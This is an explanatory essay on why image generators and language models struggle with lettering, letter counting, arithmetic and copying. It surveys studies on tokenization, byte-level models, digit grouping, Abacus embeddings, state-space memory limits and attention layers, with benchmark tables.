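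OpenAI has said that this generator is autoregressive and built into GPT-4o. One plausible explanation for why it renders English text well is that a large language model that had already learned to spell now produces the picture, with no frozen encoder in between. Outsiders can't test this because OpenAI has not disclosed the model's size or enough about its training to separate the effects of design, scale and data.

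Results from open models at least show that autoregressive generation is neither sufficient nor necessary for rendering text accurately in images. Janus Pro, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, also generates images autoregressively, but it scored 1.9% in English and 0.6% in Chinese. Two later systems, NVIDIA's autoregressive generator and the diffusion-based Qwen-Image, both scored 94.3% in English.

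The gap between GPT Image 1's English and Chinese scores suggests that data mattered too, since a generator has to learn thousands of Chinese characters but only a small number of Latin letters. GPT Image 1's successor, GPT Image 2, the model behind ChatGPT Images 2.0, scored 98.3% in Chinese, according to *SenseNova-U1.5* (2026). OpenAI may have added Chinese training pictures, enlarged the model or changed its design, but the cause is unknown because OpenAI keeps the architecture and training data secret.

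The same is true of Google's Nano Banana Pro. In a 2026 addition to his essay, Branwen called it and ChatGPT Images 2.0 "seemingly autoregressive", which is an outsider's inference.

A product can also improve its lettering without any change to the image generator. NVIDIA built a system in which language models plan the picture, the generator produces up to four candidates, and another model chooses the best. On CVTG-2K, a benchmark whose prompts ask for two to five separate pieces of text, this raised the score of NVIDIA's generator from 84.1% to 89.6%. With OpenAI's GPT-6 as the language model, the score reached 92.5%. Rewriting the prompt can also help. *GenOlympiad* (2026), a benchmark of difficult prompts of many kinds, reports that rewriting by GPT-5.6 Sol more than doubled the strict overall score of GPT-Image-2.5, from 14.9 to 33.0. That score covers much more than lettering, but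 the gain shows that a hidden step before drawing could contribute a lot to a commercial product.

### How well image generators write in late 2026

The scores below are percentages for English. NVIDIA compiled them from official reports and leaderboards, and used the lower figure where sources disagreed. The sizes exclude separate text encoders.

| System | Parameters of the generator | LongText-Bench | CVTG-2K |
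|---|---|---|---|
| GPT Image 2 | Undisclosed | 96.0 | 90.0 |
| Nano Banana Pro | Undisclosed | 97.6 | 77.9 |
| Seedream 4.5 | Undisclosed | 98.9 | 89.9 |
| Qwen-Image | 20 billion | 94.3 | 82.9 |
| Z-Image | 6 billion | 93.5 | 86.7 |
| HiDream-O1-Image | 8 billion | 97.9 | 91.3 |
| HiDream-O1-Image-Pro | Over 200 billion | 98.2 | 92.2 |
| SenseNova-U1.5 | 8 billion | 98.8 | 94.8 |

Differences of a point or two mean little, especially near the top of the scale. The benchmarks also rank individual systems differently. Nano Banana Pro has the lowest CVTG-2K score in the table, but *GenOlympiad* ranks it first among closed models for text fidelity.

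Accurate lettering no longer requires an unusually large generator. SenseNova-U1.5 has the best CVTG-2K score with 8 billion parameters, and HiDream's model with over 200 billion parameters scores less than a point higher than its 8-billion-parameter version on either test. *SenseNova-U1* (2026) reports 96.2% on the Chinese version of LongText-Bench for an 8-billion-parameter model, and SenseNova-U1.5 reached 98.9% at the same size four months later. These comparisons don't rule out a role for scale, since the smaller models may have benefited from more computation or from data that larger models produced.

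Lettering has also become partly independent of general image quality. In *Qwen-Image-Bench* (2026), professional raters gave GPT Image 2 an average of 9.1 out of 10 and GLM-Image, an open Chinese model, 2.4. Yet GLM-Image scored slightly higher on CVTG-2K, a lettering benchmark, with 91.2% against 90.0%. Developers can evidently make a generator good at lettering without making it good at everything else, as we would expect if targeted changes to data or design matter.

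SenseNova-U1.5 still gets about one word in twenty wrong on CVTG-2K. If errors were independent, a 20-word poster would be entirely correct only about a third of the time. *Qwen-Image-2.0 Technical Report* shows a sign generated by ByteDance's Seedream 5.0 Lite that omits the word "DAILY" and garbles a time as "12-8M". Qwen's developers chose the example to show their own system in a good light, but it illustrates the kind of mistake that remains.

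### Which gains have a known cause?

The table summarises the evidence by system, with the experiment of Liu and colleagues included for comparison.

| System | Date | Text encoder | Other changes | Evidence on lettering | How well can the cause be isolated? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagen | May 2022 | T5-XXL, character-blind | Larger encoder and diffusion model | Raters preferred T5-XXL to CLIP on prompts with quoted words | Partly: the encoders differ in size, data and training method |
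| Parti | June 2022 | Subword encoder trained with the generator | Growth from 350 million to 20 billion parameters | The largest model wrote short signs precisely | Fairly well, but mainly from example pictures |
| Generators of Liu and colleagues | December 2022 | T5 or byte-level ByT5 | Same pictures and training steps | ByT5 gained over 25 points | Well |
| DALL-E 3 | 2023 | T5, character-blind | New captions, new decoder, larger model | It could write, with missing or extra letters | Poorly |
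| Stable Diffusion 3 | March 2024 | Two CLIP encoders and T5-XXL, all character-blind | New autoencoder, captions and architecture; larger model | Without T5 it won 38% of typography comparisons | Well for T5, poorly for the rest |
| GPT-4o image generation | March 2025 | Undisclosed | Autoregressive; other details undisclosed | 95.6% in English, 61.9% in Chinese on LongText-Bench | Not at all |
| Qwen-Image | August 2025 | Language model with subword tokens | Synthetic text pictures, large generator | 94.3% in English on LongText-Bench | Poorly |
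| Nano Banana Pro | November 2025 | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | 97.6% in English on LongText-Bench | Not at all |
| ChatGPT Images 2.0 | 2026 | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | 96.0% in English on LongText-Bench | Not at all |

Byte-level encoders were one of several ways around the same bottleneck, and they did not become the standard one. DALL-E 3, Stable Diffusion 3 and Qwen-Image all improved at rendering text while using encoders that read subword tokens. Character-level input remained in use as an addition to an ordinary language model, as in LongCat-Image, which resembles the earlier hybrid of Liu and colleagues. Products whose designs are secret may or may not use something similar.

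A forecaster who read that experiment in December 2022 could reasonably have predicted that giving a generator access to letters would improve its spelling. But it would have been a mistake to predict that spelling would stay poor until developers made that change. Captions, synthetic pictures and larger models also brought improvements, which anyone watching only for byte-level encoders would have missed.

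## Why do language models stumble over letters, and does changing the tokenization cure it?

Language models are a simpler test of the bottleneck explanation than image generators, because they don't have to draw the letters. In the best-known example of the problem, even the largest models used to answer "two" when asked how many r's are in "strawberry", as Rabe, Clymo and Dong (2026) recall in *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling*. Most people blamed tokenization for the error.

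Tokenization could cause letter-counting mistakes in two ways. The model might not have learned which letters a token contains, or it might have learned them but be unable to use that information to count. Giving the model direct access to letters should fix the first problem, but not necessarily the second.

### How a model learns letters that it never sees

Researchers can test what a model has learned about spelling with a probe, a small classifier trained on the model's internal vectors. In 2022 Ayush Kaushal and Kyle Mahowald trained probes to tell from a token's embedding whether the token contained a particular letter, and the probes did better on larger models. That year Itay Itzhak and Omer Levy also partly reconstructed the spelling of words from embedding tables. Character-blind models had evidently learned some spelling, though it wasn't clear how.

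Sato and Sasano (2026), in *How Do Language Models Acquire Character-Level Information?*, looked for the sources of this knowledge. They first corrected the earlier measurements, concluding that Kaushal and Mahowald's highest accuracies applied only to the letter z. Long tokens are also more likely to contain any given letter, so a probe can score well just by detecting length. When they matched token lengths, probes scored 84% on GPT-J (a model with 6 billion parameters), 76% on GPT-2 and 67% on BERT (an older Google model), compared with 50% for chance.

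Sato and Sasano then trained small models on altered web text to see which clues mattered. In one version they replaced every letter at random, leaving no real words. A model with whole-word tokens learned nothing about letters from this text, but a model with BPE tokens still reached 58%.

BPE applies its merges in a fixed order, so where one token ends depends partly on the letters that follow. In a word that begins "abcd", the tokenizer may produce "a" and "bcd" if the rule for joining b and c comes before the rule for joining c and d. If the order is reversed, it may produce "ab" and "cd". Some pairs of neighbouring tokens are therefore more common than others, and a model learns something about their letters indirectly, by learning to predict the next token. When Sato and Sasano swapped the tokens at random to remove these patterns, accuracy fell to chance.

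English spelling gives more clues. For example, "ck" rarely starts a word and usually follows a short vowel. To isolate this effect, Sato and Sasano cut words into blocks of three letters, so "enterprise" became "ent", "erp", "ris" and "e". The probe scored 50% on blocks that began a word and 80% on later blocks, where the preceding letters limit what can come next.

Meaning and grammar also give clues to spelling. Words such as "slip", "slide" and "slope" share both letters and a sense of sliding, and many past-tense verbs end in "-ed". When each word is a single token, these may be the only clues available. Sato and Sasano replaced each word with the same random string each time it appeared, which kept the grammar of the sentences but broke the link between spelling and meaning. The probe's accuracy on whole-word tokens fell from 61% to 50%.

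These experiments used small models and English text, and they did not rule out direct sources such as word lists. They do explain why spelling can improve with scale even though nobody teaches it, because many weak clues add up as a model trains on more text. In one model, probe accuracy rose from 61% early in training to 67% at the end, with no sign of a jump.

### Knowing a spelling and using it

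Medium-sized models can often spell a token when asked. Hiraoka and Inui (2025), in *Spelling-out is not Straightforward*, tested four models of about 7 billion parameters on tokens with at least five letters. Meta's LLaMA3-8B spelled 94% of them correctly, while Amber-6.7B spelled 59%. In 2022, Google's PaLM needed 62 billion parameters to spell reliably. The tests differ, but the comparison suggests that more or better training data can partly make up for smaller size.

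Models that can write out "language" letter by letter often fail to name the letter at a given position. Hiraoka and Inui used probes to study this. In three of the four models, the probes could identify a token's first letter from its embedding more than 80% of the time. Later letters were harder to recover and became clear only in deeper layers, while the model was writing the word out. In LLaMA3-8B, the sharpest improvement came a little under halfway through the network.

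Some improvement in the deeper layers is inevitable, because the last layers have to produce the next letter. Still, the result suggests that a model retrieves letters one at a time as it spells, rather than starting with a complete list. When it has to give a count immediately, it has no chance to retrieve them.

Smaller models may not count letters at all. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) reports that models from the LLaMA-3.2, Qwen-2.5 and Gemma-2 families scored close to 33% on a letter-counting test, the score expected from guessing. The Qwen and Gemma models usually gave the same answer, typically "1", whatever the word. The LLaMA models spread their answers almost evenly across the possible counts.

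*Character Information in Language Models* (2026) also distinguishes the information a model stores about a word from a signal that appears late in the network in response to the question. It concludes that this late signal grows with scale. If so, larger models improve partly because they get better at using the spelling information they already store.

### Late and sudden learning

Cosma, Ruseti and colleagues (2025) studied when a model learns to work with letters. Their paper, *The Strawberry Problem: Emergence of Character-level Understanding in Tokenized Language Models*, shares its main title with the Electe newsletter but is a separate work. It explains the problem using mutual information, which measures how much one variable reveals about another:

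I(X;C) = E[log (p(x,c) / (p(x)p(c)))]

A word's identity determines its spelling, so the mutual information between the two is high. But people rarely mention the letters in the words they write, because readers can see them. Cosma and colleagues therefore argued that in ordinary text, the mutual information I(X;C) between a word's sequence of letters, C, and the text around it, X, is close to zero. They compared learning to spell with learning facts so obvious that nobody states them.

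Taken literally, the formula doesn't support that conclusion. If each word has one spelling, any context that helps to predict the word also helps to predict its letters, and language models are good at predicting words from context. The argument works better as a claim about how tokens are labeled. The model receives a number for each token, and ordinary text contains little evidence about which letters that number stands for. Sato and Sasano's results show that some evidence exists, but much of it is indirect.

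The experiments don't depend on the formula. Cosma and colleagues created artificial vocabularies of 256 to 32,768 words, in which every word was a random string of four, six or eight letters and had its own token. They trained a model with 10 million parameters on 19 tasks, using sentences of 16 such words. Seven tasks involved only whole words, such as reversing their order. The other 12 involved letters, such as deleting every "r", replacing one letter with another or writing each word backwards, and none required counting.

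When a task changed the spelling of a word, the result was usually not in the vocabulary, so the tokenizer split it into single letters. The model could therefore learn which letters a token contained by comparing inputs with outputs, which gave it much more evidence about spelling than ordinary text does.

Even so, accuracy on the letter tasks stayed near zero for a long time and then rose abruptly. The rise came later with larger vocabularies and longer words. Whole-word tasks were easier, and vocabulary size affected them less.

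Cosma and colleagues then added a small module with about 1 million parameters. It reads the letters in each token and passes this information to the main model, which still reads and writes ordinary tokens. The table shows how many training steps it took for the ability to do the letter tasks to emerge for four-letter words.

| Vocabulary | Parameters of the main model | Steps without the module | Steps with the module |
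|---|---|---|---|
| 8,192 | 10 million | More than 750,000 | 77,000 |
| 8,192 | 45 million | 180,000 | 53,000 |
| 8,192 | 150 million | 81,000 | 20,000 |
| 16,384 | 10 million | More than 750,000 | 110,000 |
| 16,384 | 45 million | 260,000 | 53,000 |
| 16,384 | 150 million | 110,000 | 45,000 |

The module let the smallest model learn about as quickly as a model 15 times its size, so changing the design could substitute for scale here and took far fewer resources. Cosma and colleagues concluded that the module made the timing of learning independent of vocabulary size. The table supports a weaker claim, because two of the three models with the module still took longer to learn with the larger vocabulary.

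Exact-match scoring probably exaggerates how sudden the learning was, because 16 words of four letters contain 64 letters and a single mistake made the whole answer wrong. Cosma and colleagues defended their measure by citing earlier research in which smoother measures changed direction at the same time. They also defined emergence as the first step at which accuracy passed 0.5%, so the table shows when models began to succeed, not when they mastered the task. Scoring can't explain the difference the module made, because both kinds of model were given the same test.

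The delay also followed a formula that Cosma and colleagues borrowed from percolation theory, which describes how scattered links suddenly join into one large network. In their version, the links connect tokens with the letters they contain, and the skill appears once the model has learned enough of these links. The theory predicts that the number of steps grows with √(|V|·K), where |V| is the vocabulary size and K is the number of letters per word, so doubling the vocabulary should multiply the delay by about 1.41. For the models without the module in the table, the delay grew by a factor of 1.44 at 45 million parameters and 1.36 at 150 million.

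This is close to what a forecaster would want, a rule that uses a property of the design to predict when a skill will appear. However, it comes from an artificial language in which all words are equally common. On Wikipedia sentences with the GPT-2 and LLaMA-2 tokenizers, the small model without the module never learned the letter tasks during the experiment, and adding the module again helped considerably.

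### Do token boundaries predict the errors?

If tokenization causes the errors, we might expect models to do worse on words that the tokenizer compresses more. *CharBench* (Uzan and Pinter, 2026) tested this with 175,000 strings of four to ten characters from a large text collection. Seven models had to count a given letter, count the distinct letters in a string, or find the first or last position of a letter. They could reply only with a number.

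| Task | Average of seven models | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Count a given letter | 77% | 89% |
| Count the different letters | 48% | 66% |
| Find a letter's first position | 44% | 65% |
| Find a letter's last position | 32% | 63% |
| All tasks | 50% | 71% |

The strawberry question belongs to the easiest of these tasks. Size alone didn't determine the results. Mistral-7B scored 72% on counting letters, while Llama-3.3-70B scored 62% with ten times as many parameters.

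The number of tokens in a word hardly mattered when models counted a given letter in it. Its average correlation with a correct answer was −0.05, compared with −0.21 for the word's length and −0.31 for the number of times the letter occurred. Models often undercounted, so words that contained the letter several times were harder.

Finding a letter's position depended more on tokenization. The best predictor of GPT-4o's accuracy was the length of the token that contained the letter, with correlations of −0.25 for first positions and −0.26 for last ones. Finding the final "n" in "cinnamon" requires information about the order of the letters inside a token as well as which letters are there, and a longer token hides more of that order. But token length still accounts for less than 7% of the variation in accuracy for either position.

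Uzan and Pinter's results don't necessarily contradict those of Cosma and colleagues, because the two studies made different comparisons. All seven models in *CharBench* used BPE, so Uzan and Pinter compared words whose letters were hidden in one token with words whose letters were hidden in several. In both cases the model must have learned which letters its tokens contain, so a weak correlation between accuracy and the number of tokens is compatible with tokenization being the main cause of the problem. Cosma and colleagues compared models with and without access to letters, which is a better test of what a design change would do. But their tasks left out counting, where *CharBench* suggests that difficulties other than tokenization matter most.

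### Showing a model the inside of its tokens

Developers can teach a subword model more about letters without abandoning tokens. *StochasTok* (Sims, Foster and colleagues, 2025) does this by occasionally splitting tokens during training. It tokenizes the text as usual, then picks tokens at random and replaces each with two shorter ones from the same vocabulary, so "example" might become "exam" and "ple". A piece can split again, sometimes down to single letters. By default, the number of attempted splits is a tenth of the number of tokens, so the tokenized text becomes at most about 10% longer.

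Sims and colleagues trained models with 50 million parameters, then fine-tuned them on word games. Each question offered four words and asked, for example, which had the most n's or which ended in "ad". Models trained on randomly split tokens quickly reached nearly perfect accuracy, while models trained on ordinary tokens did not. Splitting tokens didn't lower scores on general language benchmarks, and it gave a similar benefit in a model with 275 million parameters.

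Sims and colleagues used ordinary tokens for the fine-tuning, even for the models trained with splitting. Earlier training on words broken up in different ways was therefore enough for these models to answer questions without receiving individual letters as input. They also did well on questions about longer letter sequences than the fine-tuning had covered, so they had not just memorized answers.

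Random splitting also works on models already trained with ordinary tokens. After 30,000 training steps with ordinary tokens, the 50-million-parameter model mastered the games with 2,000 more steps of random splitting. GPT-2 also improved after 7,000 additional steps with splitting, while the same number of steps with ordinary tokens had no effect. This is good evidence that the splitting caused the gain, though only for small models fine-tuned on multiple-choice games.

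Rabe, Clymo and Dong changed the embedding instead. Their "spelling bee" embedding averages a token's usual vector with a second vector built from the token's first 16 bytes and their order. This gives the model spelling information with every token without lengthening the text. They trained models with and without this change on the same data in the same order. The largest pair had about 800 million parameters.

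| Task | Ordinary embeddings | Spelling bee embeddings |
|---|---|---|
| Count a letter | 12.6% | 27.4% |
| Name the letter at a position | 10.3% | 16.2% |
| Write a word backwards | 0% | 0% |

The model could now count the r's in "strawberry", but it still got most counting questions wrong. When asked to reverse a word, it wrote the word forwards. Direct information about letters helped the model but did not teach it the procedures the tasks require.

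The new embeddings also improved general performance slightly. Rabe and colleagues estimated that an ordinary model would need about 8% more computation to reach the same loss on test text. Scores rose on most general benchmarks, including from 67.6% to 71.6% on a set of school science questions, and fell slightly on a few.

In another experiment, Rabe and colleagues gave each token the spelling of a different, randomly chosen token, and the model kept almost three quarters of the improvement in loss. Most of this general gain may therefore come from some effect of the extra vectors other than better spelling. They did not report letter-task scores for the shuffled version.

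### Replacing tokens with bytes

A more radical solution is to let the model read bytes. Byte sequences are long and take a lot of compute to process, so recent designs such as the Byte Latent Transformer (BLT) and H-Net group bytes into patches. A small network combines the bytes in each patch, a large network processes the patches, and another small network turns the results back into bytes. BLT uses the predictability of the text to decide where patches end, while H-Net learns the boundaries during training.

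Byte-level models have not consistently beaten subword models at working with letters, though a forecaster might have expected them to do much better. *Bolmo* (Minixhofer, Murray and colleagues, 2025) compared several models on CUTE, a benchmark with tasks such as spelling words and inserting, deleting or swapping letters. Olmo 3, an ordinary subword model with 7 billion parameters, scored 56.9%. Three byte-level models of similar size did worse: BLT scored 52.3%, TFree-Hat 54.2% and EvaByte 50.8%. Among smaller models, BLT scored 37.6%, compared with 27.5% for the subword model OLMo 2, but two versions of H-Net scored 17.4% and 24.2%.

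The models learned from different data, so these comparisons are not matched. Minixhofer and colleagues suggested that Olmo 3 had probably seen much more text, which would have compensated for its lack of direct access to letters. The patches might also partly explain the results, because the large network never works on individual bytes. But they can't fully explain them, since EvaByte doesn't use this design and scored no better.

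Bolmo allows a closer comparison because Minixhofer and colleagues made it by converting Olmo 3 into a byte-level model, so most of the network started with the same knowledge. They first trained the new parts to imitate how Olmo 3 handles tokens, then trained the whole system on 39.3 billion tokens' worth of text. The conversion used less than 1% of the data normally needed to train such a model.

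The training data included a small set of CUTE-style letter exercises, with none of the test words. These exercises alone could have caused the improvement, so as a control, Minixhofer and colleagues gave the original Olmo 3 the same amount of further training on the same data without changing its tokenization. The table shows average scores. The letter tasks combine CUTE with EXECUTE, a similar benchmark in several languages.

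| Tasks | Olmo 3 | Olmo 3 after further training | Bolmo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letters | 56.0 | 71.0 | 75.1 |
| Code | 39.5 | 37.8 | 40.7 |
| Mathematics | 55.3 | 49.8 | 48.9 |
| Science, multiple choice | 66.3 | 66.1 | 65.5 |
| Other multiple choice | 77.7 | 76.6 | 75.8 |
| Other questions and text completion | 72.4 | 71.7 | 70.9 |

Bolmo's letter score was 19.1 points higher than the original Olmo 3's. The control gained 15.0 points without any change in tokenization, so most of the improvement came from the training data. The exercises made up only about 0.04% of that data. They were all in English, but what the models learned carried over to other languages, and scores on the multilingual benchmark rose from 55.1 to 69.2 for the control and 71.6 for Bolmo.

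The remaining 4.1 points are the best available estimate of what the conversion to bytes added. The figure might be different without the exercises, since Minixhofer and colleagues found that byte-level models didn't learn the skill in such short training without them. It might also be different after a longer run.

The conversion had modest drawbacks. Bolmo did worse than Olmo 3 in mathematics, but so did the control, which suggests that the further training was largely responsible. When both models used units of the same average length, Bolmo wrote about 125 bytes per second and Olmo 3 about 150. Larger patches make Bolmo faster, and it overtakes Olmo 3 at about 6.6 bytes per patch, with some loss of quality.

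ByT5's near-perfect spelling scores came from a copying task, whereas CUTE also requires a model to change the word. A conditional forecast should therefore specify the task, because a model that reads bytes can copy letters easily but may still need training to move or count them.

Splitting an existing subword model's input into single letters is not enough to make the model work with letters. In *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave three models ordinary questions split into separate characters. Gemma-2-9B lost only 4 to 8 percentage points in accuracy, while Llama-3.2-3B lost more than 30. The models internally recombined the letters into representations of the usual tokens. When Yang and colleagues removed those representations from the early layers, accuracy fell sharply, so the models depended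 on them. The questions weren't about spelling, and a model might treat the letters differently if they were.

### How newer models get around the problem

Byte-level input has not become standard. When Minixhofer and colleagues published *Bolmo* in December 2025, all leading language models still used subword tokens. Developers have found other ways to improve how well models answer questions about letters.

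One workaround is to let the model reason step by step. If it writes "s, t, r, a, w, b, e, r, r, y" before answering, the letters become separate tokens in its own text, where it can count them. This relies on spelling a token from beginning to end, which Hiraoka and Inui found models can do fairly reliably. *CharBench* allowed only a number as the answer, so its scores probably underestimate what the same models can do when they are free to spell words out.

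The method can still go wrong. *From Outcome to Representation* (2026) gives an example in which a model first labels "strawberry" an eight-letter word, then omits a letter while spelling it and counts nine. It then spells the word correctly and reaches ten, but keeps returning to its first guess and suggests that the question may have been about a different word. Sims and colleagues acknowledged that reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 had begun to do better on letter questions, but thought the increase in size and training complexity was disproportionate for such a simple task.

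Code avoids the bottleneck more completely. The model can write a one-line program that counts the r's in "strawberry", and it only has to copy the word. When the software converts the model's tokens back into text, the program receives the actual letters. The model doesn't need to have learned the spelling, so this should work equally well for an invented word. Uzan and Pinter mention code tools and instructions to spell as partial remedies, but do not measure how much either helps.

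Developers can also train models directly on letter tasks. In the Olmo 3 control, a small number of letter exercises produced a large general gain, but training on one famous example can produce a much narrower one. Rabe and colleagues published screenshots from January 2026 as evidence that developers had trained recent models specifically to count the r's in "strawberry". A correct answer to that question is therefore weak evidence that a model can count letters in other words.

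By November 2025 the most advanced models answered the original question correctly, but Rabe and colleagues could still find variants that the models got wrong, and published examples from ChatGPT 5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini. Gemini failed when they added an extra r to "strawberry" and a distracting remark in parentheses. Misspelled and invented words also caused errors. They found these examples after a few attempts and did not report how often the models failed.

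Tokenizers often break misspelled words into shorter pieces, which should hide fewer letters from the model. If a model still miscounts the letters, it may have recognised the intended word and counted the letters in its normal spelling. Cosma and colleagues mention earlier research in which language models wrongly corrected misspelled words, and Yang and colleagues show that models readily rebuild familiar words from fragments. If models miscount for this reason, byte-level input alone might not remove the error.

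The screenshots are more than a year old and show models that are no longer the newest, so they don't establish which variants today's best systems fail on. A useful test would ask models about newly invented and misspelled words, and compare their accuracy when they answer immediately, reason step by step, or use code. Correct immediate answers would show that a model has learned to use the letters inside its tokens, whereas a model that succeeds only with code is working around the bottleneck.

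## Do arithmetic, copying and recall show the same pattern?

Researchers mostly studied tokenization's role in spelling after models had failed at it. For several other narrow skills, researchers first used a suspected mechanism or a mathematical proof to identify what a design lacked, and then ran the experiment. These cases are a better test of whether design predicts skill, though some of the predictions were much more precise than others.

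### Adding numbers in groups of three digits

The tokenizer for OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had a token for every number of one, two or three digits, and it split longer numbers into groups of three from the left. In *Tokenization counts*, Singh and Strouse (2024) suspected that this would interfere with addition. The table shows one of their sums, 8302080 + 3529456, with the digits grouped from the left and from the right.

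| Grouping | First number | Second number | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the left | 830 208 0 | 352 945 6 | 118 315 36 |
| From the right | 8 302 080 | 3 529 456 | 11 831 536 |

When the groups start from the right, the last token of every number holds the hundreds, tens and units, so the model can add tokens in matching positions and carry. When they start from the left, a token's place value depends on the number's length. Here the answer is one digit longer than the numbers being added, so its tokens don't line up with theirs. Its first token, 118, is the sum of 83 and 35, which are only parts of the tokens 830 and 352.

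Singh and Strouse couldn't change OpenAI's tokenizer, so they wrote numbers with commas to make it group digits from the right. They gave the models 90 problems, each with eight worked examples in the prompt. GPT-3.5 got 75.6% right without commas and 97.8% with them, and GPT-4 went from 84.4% to 98.9%. Using "#" instead of commas worked about as well, so the familiar look of commas doesn't explain the gain. Separators that still grouped digits from the left didn't help, so the extra computation that comes with extra tokens doesn't explain it either.

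On a larger set of 1,300 problems without separators, GPT-3.5 got about 94% right when the answer had as many digits as at least one of the numbers being added, but only 8% when the answer was longer than both. In almost all of these wrong answers, the first three digits were correct and the fourth, which begins the second token, was wrong.

Singh and Strouse had not expected this pattern, and misalignment doesn't fully explain it. In two thirds of the easier problems, the numbers being added had different lengths, so their tokens didn't line up, yet the model usually answered correctly. The suspected mechanism correctly predicted which grouping would work better, but not which digit would be wrong.

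GPT-3.5 also did nearly as well on problems written without commas when the prompt led it to add them before solving. A later version of GPT-4 was much less sensitive to how the digits were grouped, but GPT-4 Turbo, which Singh and Strouse presumed to be smaller, was more sensitive than that version. As with spelling, scale seems to have partly made up for the tokenization, though OpenAI had not disclosed the models' sizes.

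Developers still haven't settled on one way to tokenize numbers. According to *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (2026), Qwen models give each digit its own token, while newer Llama models and OpenAI's open models have tokens for numbers of up to three digits. *IGC* (2025) found that Llama 3.1 groups digits from the left. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) cites Singh and Strouse as the reason its tokenizer groups digits from the right.

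Singh and Strouse thought the ideal experiment would train the same model on the same data with different number tokens, but considered it too expensive for academics. Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2026), in *When Tokenization is Secretly Output Supervision*, ran a small version of this experiment on sums of three-digit numbers. They varied the tokens in the question and the answer separately, and wrote all numbers with the units digit first. The table shows the average accuracy of the five best saved models for each combination.

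| Numbers in the question | Number in the answer | Sums fully correct |
|---|---|---|
| Single digits | Single digits | 100.0% |
| Single digits | One token | 98.9% |
| One token | Single digits | 98.6% |
| One token | One token | 85.3% |

Baeumel and colleagues predicted that the answer's tokens would matter most. A model that writes 578 as one token must work out all three digits at once, and training gives it no credit for getting two right. Their training curves support the prediction, since models that answered in single digits learned quickly and reliably however the question was written. The scores in the table fit it less well. Compared with using whole-number tokens for both question and answer, splitting only the question into digits helped as much as splitting only the answer.

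### Marking the column of each digit

When adding numbers, a model has to match units with units and tens with tens, even with one token per digit. Most language models are transformers, in which each token can draw on information from earlier tokens. Transformers usually get the order of tokens from their positions in the whole text, which don't directly show which column of a sum a digit belongs to.

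McLeish, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Can Do Arithmetic with the Right Embeddings*, suspected that identifying each digit's column was harder for transformers than the addition itself. Earlier researchers had provided some evidence for this by improving accuracy with a marker letter before each digit, but the markers doubled the length of the answer. McLeish and colleagues instead added a vector, called an Abacus embedding, to each digit to encode its place within its number. They wrote numbers with the units first, so digits in the same column always received the same vector.

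During training, the count started from a random number between 1 and 100, so that the model would also learn the vectors for columns beyond the longest training examples. The models trained for one day on a single graphics processor, using sums of numbers with up to 20 digits. Standard transformers with the new embeddings solved 92.9% of longer problems, with numbers of up to 100 digits. The best models, which reused the same layers several times, solved 99.1%. Some solved problems with 120 digits, which is six times the training length. The previous record was two and a half times the training length.

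The experiment confirmed the diagnosis, but only for small models that McLeish and colleagues trained from scratch on arithmetic. It doesn't show how much the same change would help a general language model.

### Why a fixed memory limits copying

For copying, researchers were able to prove a limit, not just suspect a mechanism. A transformer keeps a record of every token it has read, so its memory grows with the text, and long texts take a lot of computing resources to process. State-space models such as Mamba avoid this by compressing everything they have read into a state, a fixed-size block of numbers.

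A state of *b* bits can take at most 2^*b* values. Once the model has read a string and begins to copy it, its output depends only on the state, so it can produce at most 2^*b* different copies. An alphabet of *D* symbols has *D*^*L* strings of length *L*, and if all are equally likely, the model can copy at most a fraction 2^*b*/*D*^*L* of them correctly. A random letter of the English alphabet carries about 4.7 bits, so a state of 1,000 bits could hold any string of 212 letters but only a tiny fraction of 300-letter strings.

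Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2024) proved this limit in *Repeat After Me* and also showed that a two-layer transformer can copy very long strings. It finds where the last few symbols it wrote appear in the original string, then writes the symbol that follows them. The required size grows only with the logarithm of the string's length.

Jelassi and colleagues then trained models with about 160 million parameters to copy random letters. Transformers needed about 100 times fewer examples than Mamba to learn strings of up to 300 letters. In another test, models trained on strings of up to 50 letters had to copy longer ones. Mamba's accuracy fell to zero almost immediately, while the best transformer copied strings of 1,000 letters almost perfectly.

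The difference also appeared in models trained on ordinary text. Given a list of at least 70 names and phone numbers, a transformer with 410 million parameters looked up numbers more accurately than a Mamba model with 2.8 billion. Yet Mamba models were generally slightly better than transformers of the same size at predicting text, so forecasters could not have predicted this difference from a general measure of quality.

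The counting argument doesn't explain all of these failures, because it guarantees failure only beyond a certain length, and the models failed on much shorter texts. Jelassi and colleagues noted that a state of 1,000 numbers of 32 bits each could store at least 2,000 tokens, and that the larger Mamba models had enough room for texts they still failed to copy. The models evidently hadn't learned in training to use that room well.

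When the question came before the text, the fixed-memory models learned the task perfectly and still succeeded on texts longer than those in training. This supports the explanation that memory was the problem, because models that had already read the question could ignore text irrelevant to it.

### Restoring recall with a few attention layers

Predicting ordinary text often requires a little copying. If an article mentions Tim Rice and later says "Tim", a good model should recall the surname. In *Zoology*, Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues (2023) trained 17 language models with different designs to measure how much this ability matters. Several used gated convolutions, which combine earlier tokens with weights that stay the same regardless of the text. These models predicted text less well than transformers. On average, 82% of the gap came from tokens that the model could have recalled from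 earlier in the passage, although such tokens made up only 6.4% of the text.

On these tokens, a transformer with 70 million parameters did better than a convolution model with 1.4 billion, so scale did not make up for the difference in architecture. The gap was unexpected because convolution models had perfectly solved earlier artificial tests of recall. Those tests required only one recall per sequence and used a small vocabulary, whereas real text requires many recalls at varying distances.

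Transformers use attention to find earlier information. For each token, the model computes a query, a vector that represents the information to retrieve, and compares it with a key from every earlier token. The model then draws information mainly from the tokens whose keys match best. Arora and colleagues predicted that adding a little attention would restore recall, and inserted it into three layers of a convolution model with about 360 million parameters. They measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better.

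| Model | Perplexity on recallable tokens |
|---|---|
| Convolutions only | 5.98 |
| Attention for randomly chosen tokens | 6.17 |
| Attention only for tokens that had appeared before | 2.35 |
| Attention for all tokens | 1.95 |
| Ordinary transformer | 1.98 |

The random version is a useful control. It also added attention, but not where recall needed it, and had no benefit.

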